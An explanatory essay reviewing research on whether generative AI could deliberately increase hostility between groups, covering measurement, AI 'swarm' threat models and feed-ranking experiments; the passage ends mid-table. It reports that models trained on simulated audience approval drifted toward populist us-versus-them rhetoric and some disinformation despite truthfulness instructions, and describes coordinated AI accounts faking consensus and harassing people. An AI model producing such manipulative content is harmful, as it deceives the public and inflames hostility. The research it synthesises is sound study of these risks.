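# How Much Could Generative AI Deliberately Increase Hostility Between Groups?

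## What intergroup hostility is and how its growth is measured

Intergroup hostility is dislike, contempt, discrimination or violence directed at people because of the group they belong to. The groups may be parties, nations, religions or ethnic groups. Governments, parties and private agitators have long tried to stir it up, with pamphlets, then radio, and more recently networks of fake accounts on social media. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has given them another tool. It can write a hostile post, adapt it to different readers and hold a conversation with any of them at very low cost. People disagree about how much hostility a deliberate effort could add this way, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

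Psychologists call the group a person identifies with the ingroup, and a group they see as other the outgroup. Loyalty to the ingroup does not require ill will toward the outgroup. *The Psychology of Prejudice* (Brewer, 1999) describes a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as trustworthiness and honesty, but how highly a group rated itself was essentially uncorrelated with how much distance it kept from outsiders. Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. People give more rewards to members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary, but this bias nearly disappears when they hand out unpleasant outcomes instead.

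Brewer argues that attachment to one's own group can turn into hostility when people believe their group's moral rules are absolute and so feel contempt for those who live by other rules. Perceived threat, real or imagined, can also turn attachment into hostility. Among Black South Africans, for example, strong identification with their own group went together with negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict, but not toward English-speaking Whites. Divisive content is a deliberate attempt to create these conditions by presenting an outgroup as threatening, immoral or contemptible.

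### From dislike to violence

The mildest form of hostility is dislike, a cold feeling toward members of the outgroup. Prejudice is broader. Oklahoma State University's textbook chapter *Social Categorization, Stereotyping, and Discrimination* defines it as an unjustifiable negative attitude toward an outgroup or its members, and counts fear, disgust and hatred among its forms.

Dehumanizing a group means regarding its members as less than fully human. During the 2014 Gaza war, Bruneau and Kteily (2017), in *The enemy as animal*, showed 521 Israelis a drawing of an ape rising by stages into a modern human and asked them to place several groups along it on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they placed Palestinians about 40 points below Israelis. A sample of 354 Palestinians dehumanized Israelis to a comparable degree. The Israelis also rated their hatred, hostility and anger toward Palestinians.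 These emotions only roughly predicted how much a respondent dehumanized Palestinians, with a correlation of 0.47 (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one).

Willingness to discriminate is readiness to treat outgroup members worse, for example by passing over a job applicant. Hatred is only one possible motive. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue that ingroup favouritism is plausibly a larger source of discrimination in the United States today than hostility toward outgroups, so a count of discriminatory acts is a poor measure of hatred. Some researchers observe behaviour directly. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, for example, used economic games to see how people treat political opponents.

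Surveys can measure support for violence because it is an opinion. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans how far they thought members of their own party were justified in using violence for political goals, and when it was acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders. Violence itself is much harder to study because it is rare, it is recorded in police files and death counts, and researchers may not expose people to a hate campaign to see whether they attack someone.

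Most experiments on media and messages measure only dislike, which is a problem because the layers of hostility often don't rise and fall together. When Stray and colleagues changed what people saw on social media for up to about four months, feelings toward the parties improved slightly, but support for violence did not change significantly. Whether hostile feelings eventually lead to violence is a separate question with its own evidence.

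### Thermometers, distances and standard deviations

Researchers usually measure dislike with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other side. Someone who gives members of their own party 80 degrees and members of the other party 30 has a gap of 50 degrees.

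The gap can widen in two ways. If a person's rating of the other side falls from 30 to 25, the gap widens to 55 and hostility has grown. If their rating of their own side rises from 80 to 85, the gap also widens to 55, but they don't dislike the other side any more than before. Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees, but part of that change came from participants cooling toward their own side, so warmth toward the other side rose by less than 1.5 degrees. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) asked only about the other party, which measures hostility more directly. Adding hostile political posts to people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) for a week left warmth toward that party 2.48 degrees lower than in a comparison group. Stray and colleagues compare their change in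 the gap with the 2.1 degrees of warming from Piccardi's opposite treatment, which is a change in only one of the two ratings that make up the gap.

Thermometers have other weaknesses. A reading of 20 could mean fear, anger or contempt, and Brewer notes that contempt and disgust tend to make people avoid a group rather than attack it. Readings also depend on who is being rated. Citizens often dislike the other side's politicians more than its voters, according to a review by Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues (2026), *The evolving study of political polarization*. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, show that vague questions exaggerate hostility because respondents rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other party. These faults matter more for claims about how hostile a country is than for experiments in which the treatment and control groups answer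 the same question.

Social-distance questions are closer to everyday behavior. Stray and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, having friends from the other party, and other surveys include questions about marriage across party lines. Answers to these questions can change less than feelings do.

To compare results on different scales, researchers use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. In a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. Suppose that thermometer scores have an SD of 25 degrees, which is an assumed figure. A fall of 2.5 degrees is then

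2.5 ÷ 25 = 0.1 SD.

If the standard deviation (SD) is 25 degrees, the cooling of about 2.5 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is almost exactly 0.1 SD. A fall of that size would move a person from the middle of the original distribution to about its 46th percentile. If the SD were 20 degrees, the same fall would be 0.125 SD.

Measured in these units, the same intervention can affect the layers of hostility differently. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports an experiment in which talking with a supporter of another party raised voters' sympathy for such people by 0.43 SD, but their comfort with having them as friends by only 0.17 SD. In an earlier study, a beer commercial in which political opponents build a bar together and then talk over a beer reduced partisan animosity among American viewers by 0.53 SD without substantially changing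 their antidemocratic attitudes.

An average also doesn't show how a change is distributed across people. A fall of 2.5 degrees in average warmth toward the other group may mean that everyone's rating fell slightly or, far more alarmingly, that one person in twenty gave a rating 50 degrees lower and the rest didn't change.

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who is assigned to a treatment, but some people never open the message or watch the video. The assigned-group effect, which papers call "intention to treat", is the average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, including those it never reached. If half of the assigned people see a set of posts and their feelings toward the other group cool by 5 degrees, while the other half see nothing and don't change, the assigned-group effect is 2.5 degrees. Researchers prefer this measure because people who choose to look at the posts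 differ from those who don't, so comparing only the people who looked with a control group would undo the randomization. But it understates the posts' effect on people who read them.

Real experiments dilute the measured effect further because they change only part of what participants see. Stray and colleagues changed feeds through a browser extension on desktop computers but not on phones, where most social media use takes place, so participants still saw ordinary feeds for part of the day. They also analysed only the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, out of 17,095 who installed it. Their estimate therefore excludes many early dropouts and is not purely a comparison of the groups as assigned.

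### Disagreeing with a policy and disliking people

Political scientists distinguish ideological polarization, in which groups' positions on issues move further apart, from affective polarization, in which groups come to dislike each other more. Two neighbours can disagree about taxes and remain friends, and Erdogan and colleagues note that dislike can intensify even where positions are not moving further apart.

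A message can change people's political opinions without making them more hostile to the other group. In an experiment on X described by Bocconi University, some users switched from a chronological feed to one selected by the platform. After seven weeks, they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime and were more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, but they did not dislike Democrats more.

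The distinction also limits what studies of real propaganda can show. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) studied the accounts that a Russian organization ran during the 2016 US election. It compared people's exposure to those accounts with changes in their positions on eight policy issues, such as tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border, and with changes in how far apart they placed the two candidates. Those are sensible measures of political persuasion, but a campaign could fail on all of them and still have made Americans think worse of one another. Conversely, an AI chatbot that persuades someone to support stricter immigration limits has not necessarily made that person despise immigrants.

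### What a campaign has to accomplish

To add to hostility in the world, a deliberate campaign normally has to complete a chain of five links:

1. Make the content.
2. Get it seen, preferably by people whose feelings can still change. A post that only committed haters read has little left to do.
3. Change feelings toward the outgroup, and not just opinions about policy.
4. Make the change last.
5. Change behaviour, from whom people hire or avoid to whom they attack.

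The effects multiply along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign reaches one person in ten and lowers their warmth toward the other group by 2.5 degrees, and that half of this fall remains after a month. The average fall across the population is then 0.1 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 degrees, or 0.005 SD on the assumption above. Writing a hundred times as many posts increases this average only if the extra posts reach more people, lower their warmth further or make the fall last longer.

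The chain is a simplification. In a tense town, a false rumour can bring a crowd into the street the same evening without any lasting change in people's feelings. People who see a post may also share it, giving the campaign reach it did not pay for.

Which links in the chain AI makes easier depends on what the AI does. AI that writes content reduces the work of making it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can draft a post in hundreds of versions and dozens of languages in the time a person takes to write one. A campaign can also test more versions when each takes little work to make, which could help it find the ones that change feelings. But people have no more attention to give, and every rival campaign, advertiser and ordinary user has the same tools.

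Feed-ranking AI automatically chooses and orders the posts a user sees. It is older than today's generative AI, and the platform usually controls it rather than the campaigner, but it can still work in the campaigner's favour. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a simple chronological order and found that the ranked posts expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity toward political outgroups. Language models can now rank posts too. Piccardi and colleagues used one to identify hostile political posts and move them up or down in the feed, but the posts themselves came from the ordinary flow of X. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about seeing more hostile posts, but not about whether AI writes more divisive posts than people do.

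Conversational AI can answer a person's own doubts one at a time, as a door-to-door canvasser would. It can argue for a position openly (overt persuasion) or slip arguments for it into conversations about other things (covert persuasion). AI probably saves the most labor in conversation, because a human would have to spend an hour talking to each person. A campaign still needs to get people to talk to its chatbot, or to control one they already use.

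The case that AI makes lasting change cheaper is weaker. An AI can repeat a message indefinitely, but repetition may not achieve much. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments designed to reduce animosity between American partisans. The average shift was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and it decayed within two weeks. In the paper's two large experiments, giving people several treatments at once or repeating them over time did not produce substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. These treatments were meant to reduce hostility, and increases in hostility may fade more slowly, particularly where the news keeps giving people new reasons for it. AI can also make appeals to act cheaper to write and deliver, but acting on them still takes willing people and an opportunity, and may carry a risk of arrest.

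## Three views of how much AI could do

Estimates of how much hostility AI could add differ mainly because researchers disagree about what has held campaigns back. Some think campaigns have been short of labour, so AI could add a great deal by supplying it at almost no cost. Others think the shortage has been of attention and willing listeners, and expect AI to add little. A third group expects a small average effect but thinks the average is the wrong number to look at, because most of the harm happens to a few people, in a few places and at a few moments.

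Most work in this debate is about misinformation, elections or democracy, and little is about hatred between groups. Its arguments therefore need some adapting, and several are weaker or stronger when the aim is to divide people rather than win a vote.

### The case for a large effect

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories and work toward a shared goal while varying what they write. The accounts adjust to reactions as they come in, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

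Their starting point is a campaign that seems to have achieved little. During the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the researchers who studied it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, so it may not have failed on its own terms. But they think it shows the limits of human staff, who cost money, post at a human pace and can try only so many versions of a message. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

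1. Human labour limited how much past campaigns could write, in how many languages, and for how long.
2. AI can do the same work for very little money without making the content less convincing.
3. It can also test messages against the audience's response and keep the ones that work.
4. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and thousands of coordinated accounts can fake that impression.
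5. Social media tends to reward outrage and appeals to group identity, so hostile messages get extra distribution.

The conclusion is that a small group could now sustain a kind of pressure on public opinion that even a state could not sustain before.

There is decent evidence that AI lets propagandists produce more without lowering the quality. Wack and colleagues studied a Russian propaganda website that began using AI and greatly increased its output. They compared articles from before and after the change, and PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that readers found both sets persuasive and the site equally credible. The increased output may not have reached more readers, however.

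The most direct experiment on testing messages is in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. Another model played an audience of 20 characters, who read two competing statements and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the statements that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each statement.

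The trained models' statements beat those of the untrained models 52% to 55% of the time. They also contained more populist rhetoric, which sets "the people" against a corrupt or dangerous enemy. The share of populist statements rose from about 27% to 30% for Qwen, and from 23% to 24–25% for Llama. In one case, a line praising a candidate as a defender of the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". El and Zou had not asked for populism and had told the models to stay truthful. Populism also rose when they described the audience by age, income and education instead of by life story, with a relative increase of 14% to 25%.

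The results on disinformation are much less consistent. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation in social media posts, comes only from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. In the election statements, disinformation rose by about a quarter with one simulated audience and did not rise on average with the other.

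The finding on populism still holds, and it matters here because populist rhetoric is close to divisive content. Rewarding a model for winning approval produced more us-against-them language as a by-product, and an agitator who wanted such language would presumably get more of it. But the audience was software, and El and Zou checked their results on real people only for sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. They didn't measure whether reading the political statements made anyone dislike other people.

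Even a well-tested message has to spread to reach many people. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in 2021 that posts by American politicians and news outlets spread further on Facebook and Twitter when they mentioned the other political side. The swarm paper, which Van Bavel and van der Linden also co-wrote, argues that friendly swarms could not simply cancel out hostile ones, because civil messages spread less well and decent organisations won't impersonate people or exploit their fears. The 2021 finding is a correlation, and posts about opponents may have spread further partly because they concerned bigger news. But it fits with what Milli and colleagues found about Twitter's engagement-based ranking.

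Faked consensus may be the most important of these ideas for hostility. Someone who reads one furious post about a minority can dismiss its author as a crank, but if forty apparently unconnected people in the same town make similar complaints over several months, contempt for that minority starts to look like common sense. Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms that feed each community its own version of events to keep groups apart, and swarms that harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life. If those who withdraw are the conciliatory ones, each side will mostly hear from the other side's worst members.

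All of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on conditions, and think they are most likely where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to verify who runs an account. They also expect some people to protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. There is evidence for the claims about production, but not for the claim that the need for human labour limited the Russian operation. If 1% of users saw most of its posts because those users liked such posts, a hundred times as many posts might have gone to the same 1%.

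### The case for a small effect

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, think AI-written misinformation would usually gain very little additional readership. Information has no effect until someone sees it, and people's attention is limited. Extra supply would therefore increase consumption only if misinformation were scarce or people wanted more than they could find. They argue that neither is true, because misinformation is free and abundant online and the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small number of very active users consume most of it. These users differ from others in their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not in having better access to misinformation.

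They respond similarly to the worry about quality. Anyone could already make a lie look respectable with Photoshop, and many successful fakes are just real pictures with false captions. They also argue that, because people see far more reliable than misleading material, AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misleading content gained more reading. If people see fifty reliable items for every misleading one, a 1% gain for reliable items adds as much reading as a 50% gain for misleading ones.

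AI can personalise a message for its reader, but it doesn't make reaching that reader cheaper. Simon, Altay and Mercier regard this cost as the bottleneck.

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) multiplies the number of people reached by the average effect per person, as in the chain, and argues that reach varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose an ordinary hostile post reaches 1,000 people and lowers each person's warmth toward an outgroup by 0.1 degrees, for a total of 100 "person-degrees". A carefully tested version with three times the effect and the same reach produces 300. An ordinary version that reaches 100,000 people produces 10,000. A campaign that uses AI to polish its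 wording is therefore improving the factor that has less room to grow.

That doesn't settle the argument, though, because a swarm can also try to increase its reach by sharing and liking its own posts until a ranking system promotes them. The dispute is then whether AI can manufacture exposure, and there is much less evidence on that than on wording.

The other half of the sceptical case is that people who do see a message mostly stay as they were. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, came back to the subject after the elections of 2024 and argued that AI had mattered far less than predicted, and less than politicians' own willingness to lie. They lean on a large body of field research on campaigning:

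- A pooled analysis of 40 field experiments on contact and advertising by US campaigns put the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero.
- An eight-month online campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each and had minimal impact.
- When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, they found no change in candidates' favourability, in turnout or in polarization.

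The experiment on removing ads is the most useful one here because it measured polarization as well as votes. The figure of 754 ads is also hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition alone will eventually sway people.

Part of the 2023 argument is now weaker, because it is no longer safe to assume that persuasion is difficult when a person talks with an AI system. Simon, Altay and Mercier called it unproven that AI could write more persuasive personalised content, and set aside the idea of chatbots forming relationships with people as entirely speculative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views on policy more than world-champion debaters did. The paper also cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold conversations with voters.

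But the sceptical conclusion can still hold on narrower grounds. The AI's effect in the same research fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot arguing covertly had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. In the newest general statement of the sceptical position, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) concede that AI makes content easy to produce. They expect that most people will still consume little political news, and that changing public opinion durably and on a large scale will stay difficult.

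This carries over poorly to hostility in one respect, because the ratio of 20 to 100 depends on misleading content being rare, and hostile content isn't rare in the same way. A post can stir up contempt for an outgroup using a true story about a crime, or no facts at all, and it can come from a senator or a national newspaper. But if people already see plenty of hostile posts, an AI-written one will often replace one a human wrote.

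The evidence on campaigning also comes mostly from attempts to win people over. Simon and Altay say that mass persuasion usually fails when it goes against what people already prefer or value, but divisive content often fits those preferences and values. They doubt that repetition persuades people in general, citing a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. That effect wouldn't help a candidate win over Democrats, but it would help someone trying to push the two parties apart, because it moved their beliefs in opposite directions.

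### The case for a small average and a large tail

Budak and colleagues, who reviewed the behavioural research in *Nature* in 2024, take a view between these positions. They found that most people see little false and inflammatory content, and that exposure is highest among "a narrow fringe with strong motivations to seek out such information". Simon and Altay quote this passage in support of their own view, and it does support them as far as the average goes. But a small average effect is compatible with serious harm if a few people take in most of the hostile material and are also the readiest to act on it.

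Take a country of 50 million adults where a campaign gets through to 1% of them and lowers their warmth toward a minority by 10 degrees, while nobody else changes. Average warmth falls by

0.01 × 10 = 0.1 degrees,

or 0.004 SD if the standard deviation is 25 degrees. A simple two-group experiment would need roughly a million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. Meanwhile half a million people have become markedly more hostile.

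The effect may also vary between countries. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and can't rule out larger harm elsewhere. One reason to expect it is that political campaigns and slanted media generally have larger effects outside consolidated democracies, according to the literature summarised in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025). Another is that platforms have often applied their measures against false and biased information unequally between English-speaking countries and other regions, as Goldstein and colleagues observe in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023).

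AI plausibly saves operators the most work where platforms have invested least in moderation. A well-funded state could already write convincing posts in English, but writing them in a language with few speakers, for a town the operators had never visited, was harder, and AI may remove that obstacle. Nyhan and colleagues, though sceptical about persuasion, expect some of AI's largest political effects to come from helping actors with little capacity of their own do more. They also worry that governments that control AI development can build their preferred narratives into it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks that swarms pose to democracy and development in Africa.

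Private messaging sharpens these differences because hostile material can spread where moderators and researchers have no public feed to watch. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) estimates that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and that propaganda and hateful speech reach the most people, ahead of misinformation. The estimate is based on the size of the groups that received each message, so it counts everyone who could have seen a message, many of whom may have scrolled past it.

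The sceptics' own premises suggest that AI-written content would find an audience in a crisis. Simon, Altay and Mercier allow that extra supply spreads if demand is going unmet. Demand is ordinarily met, but in the hours after a bombing or a disputed election result, it far exceeds supply because everyone wants to know who was responsible and reliable reporters don't yet know. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger impact where few other messages are circulating, though they see no reason why it should be more effective than authentic content even then. But in a crisis, AI content may only need to arrive before authentic content does.

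This position has two weaknesses. People who seek out hateful material are usually hateful already, so those who see the most may have the least room to get worse. Their high exposure would then be a result of their hostility and weak evidence of what caused it. The position is also hard to refute, because any experiment that finds no average effect might have missed large effects in rare cases. Researchers can test it only by directly measuring the heaviest consumers, the tense weeks and the poorly moderated countries, which are the cases with the least data.

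### Where the views part

**Dose.** Everyone agrees that more hostile content can have a larger effect, but they disagree about how fast the effect levels off. Suppose every week of extra hostile posts cooled people's feelings by about 2.5 degrees, as Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. A reader who began at 40 degrees would reach zero in sixteen weeks. That doesn't happen to most heavy users of social media, so the effect must level off or fade at some point. The case for a large effect depends on it continuing to build for a long time under steady pressure from a swarm. The experiment with 754 ads suggests that it may not, but those ads were recognisable as ads and were about candidates.

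**From beliefs to hatred.** The best evidence that AI can persuade people concerns opinions about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective persuaders were those who made the most checkable claims in a conversation. Making many claims may work well for shifting someone's view on a tax, but it is less clear that it can make a person feel disgust at their neighbours. Disgust may depend more on a perceived threat or a humiliating story. People who expect large effects tend to assume that skill at changing policy views carries over to creating hatred. Sceptics can reply that feelings about groups are older and harder to change than views on policy.

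**Reach.** The disagreement is partly about how many people a campaign needs to reach. To raise average hostility across a country, it has to get beyond the fringe to people who aren't looking for it, and platforms can make that harder by verifying their users. Schroeder and colleagues think accounts that pass for ordinary members of a community can reach those people, with real users sharing the material further. Sceptics expect the posts to get little attention, like most others. Someone worried about the most hostile few, rather than the average, would be alarmed even by a campaign that never left the fringe.

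**Violence.** A sceptic can be right about public opinion and still wrong about violence, because violence takes few people. In a country of 50 million adults, one person in 100,000 is 500 people, enough for a series of attacks. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins, and tip people who are already angry into action. Thermometer scores can't confirm or rule this out, because a national survey of 2,000 respondents would include, on average, only 0.02 of those 500 people.

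## Does seeing more hostile posts make people more hostile?

The most direct test is Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, because they changed how many hostile posts people saw and left most of the feed alone. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder toward the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. In larger experiments, researchers changed the order of posts or the accounts they came from and found no change in hostility. The results probably differ because the teams changed different things, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

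### A week of more hostile feeds

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues paid American Democrats and Republicans $20 to install a browser extension and use X daily on a computer. They admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which ruled out about a quarter of those they screened. The extension caught each batch of posts before the participant saw it. A small model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, checked each of those for eight features:

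- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for violence against the other party
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- rejection of facts that favour the other party's view.

A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts in people's ordinary feeds met that standard, making up roughly one in ten of all posts.

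For the first three days, the extension changed nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline. For the next seven, it altered the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. There were two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts, drawn at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts that X had recently recommended to other participants of the same political leaning. The extra posts were therefore probably attacks on the other party by people on the reader's own side.

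| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85.4 down (median 22) | 10.9 up (median 5.4) |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using X | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |
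| Anger while using X, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using X, 0 to 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The brackets contain 95% intervals, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. These figures come from the November 2024 preprint. *Science* published the experiment a year later as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, with the same 1,256 participants and an effect of two points in each direction.

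Participants saw only about four extra hostile posts a day, fewer than "11 posts a day" suggests. They looked at an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile, and the increase was 23.1%. The extension inserted more than four, but people don't scroll through everything that loads. In the other experiment, participants saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day, and their feelings changed by about the same amount. Perhaps each inserted post had a larger effect because the inserted posts were among the most hostile available. But the intervals are so wide that either effect could be several times larger than the other.

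Each result is weak evidence on its own. If the true cooling were exactly 2.48 degrees, an exact repeat of the experiment would find a statistically significant effect only a little more than half the time. But the two experiments involved different people, and feelings moved in the expected direction in both. If adding and removing hostile posts have equal and opposite effects, pooling the two results gives a change of about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.8. Together, the results are decent evidence that hostile posts cool feelings, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

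Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, either. They knew that the extension might change their feeds, but 74.2% noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made. Dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups. The team detected no difference between how Democrats and Republicans responded, though a sample of this size would reveal only large differences between subgroups.

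Participants who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness when asked inside the feed. In the survey after the experiment, the team found no significant difference in how often people remembered feeling those emotions during the week. But participants who had seen more hostile posts still felt colder toward the other party the day after the experiment. The team didn't measure this again, so the experiment can't show how long the coldness lasted.

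Piccardi and colleagues also looked at which of the eight features were associated with colder feelings. Open animosity toward the other party, opposition to cooperation and one-sided treatment of facts stood out. This analysis was exploratory, and the features often appeared together in the same posts, so it is only weak evidence about which content causes colder feelings.

### What "three years of polarization" means

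News coverage of the experiment mostly led by equating the two-point improvement with about three years of change in the attitudes of the general US population. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) made this comparison, as did Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*. Readers could easily conclude that a week on X can cause or reverse three years of worsening attitudes.

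The claim rests on a division. The top number is the difference in warmth toward the other party between treated and untreated participants on the day after the experiment. The bottom number is the average yearly growth of affective polarization in the United States. Piccardi and colleagues equate 2.11 degrees with 3 years and 2.48 degrees with 3.6 years, so they must be using a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year:

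2.11 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.7 and 2.48 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.7.

The answer depends heavily on the yearly rate we divide by. According to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party grew by about 0.6 points a year over four decades. At that rate, 2.48 degrees equals about four years of growth. But the gap is the difference between two ratings, and the experiment measured only one of them.

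A slow trend also makes any effect look large when the effect is converted into years. In a country where polarization had grown half as fast, the same 2.48 degrees would equal seven years of change, and where it hadn't grown at all, the effect couldn't be expressed in years. The comparison gives readers a fair sense of scale, provided they remember how slow the national trend was.

The comparison becomes misleading when people multiply it. A national trend consists of changes that lasted, because each year started where the previous one ended, but the experiment measured a difference the day after treatment stopped. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood pooled treatments that produced an average improvement of 5.4 points. By the same arithmetic, that improvement would have undone almost eight years of polarization, but it decayed within two weeks.

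The timing of the responses is also weak evidence against steady accumulation. If feelings had cooled by the same amount each day, the average fall during the week would have been about half the fall at the end. Instead, participants who saw more hostile posts were 2.56 degrees colder on average during the week and 2.48 degrees colder the day after. In the experiment with fewer hostile posts, the effect was larger during the week than at the end. The effect seems to arrive quickly and then level off. But the placement of the questions may have inflated the results during the week, because the extension asked them just after the places where it added or removed hostile posts, when any reaction would be fresh.

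Months of exposure could still have a larger effect than a week. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge altered feeds for months and narrowed the gap by only about 1.5 degrees. That makes a strong build-up less likely, although its algorithms did other things besides hiding hostile posts.

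### Experiments that changed feeds without changing hostility

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on several large experiments. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one. Users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the team detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes. In another, described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Reshares had supplied a lot of political news, but removing them had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions.

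One possible explanation is that these researchers tested turning ranking off rather than on. Almost all of their participants had used ranked feeds for years, and if ranking had already changed them, a few months without it might not change them back. The experiment on X that Bocconi University described, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), was designed to check this. In 2023, about a quarter of its participants had chosen X's chronological feed, so the team could switch ranking on for some people and off for others. They assigned users at random to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

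Switching ranking on shifted people's opinions modestly compared with those of people who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.11 standard deviations toward conservative policy priorities and 0.12 toward the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after ranking was switched off.

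Hostility didn't change when the researchers switched ranking on or off. They measured it with an index that combined party identification with feelings toward the two parties. The index changed by −0.004 SD when they switched ranking on and by 0.002 SD when they switched it off. Their reported figures imply that a true effect of more than about 0.04 SD is unlikely for either switch, which is a much tighter limit than "no significant effect" usually implies. But party identification hardly ever changes in seven weeks, so including it could have hidden a small change in feelings.

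The result also limits how much long-term exposure can explain. Long-term exposure is a good explanation for why a chronological feed on Facebook might not change policy opinions. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of effect on hostility, because hostility didn't rise on X even among people who were new to the ranked feed. Piccardi and colleagues also warmed regular X users' feelings by taking hostile posts out of their feeds, so years of exposure don't seem to make those feelings impossible to change.

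### Order, source and hostile content

The experiments look less contradictory when one compares what each team did to the feed.

| Experiment | What changed in the feed | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|
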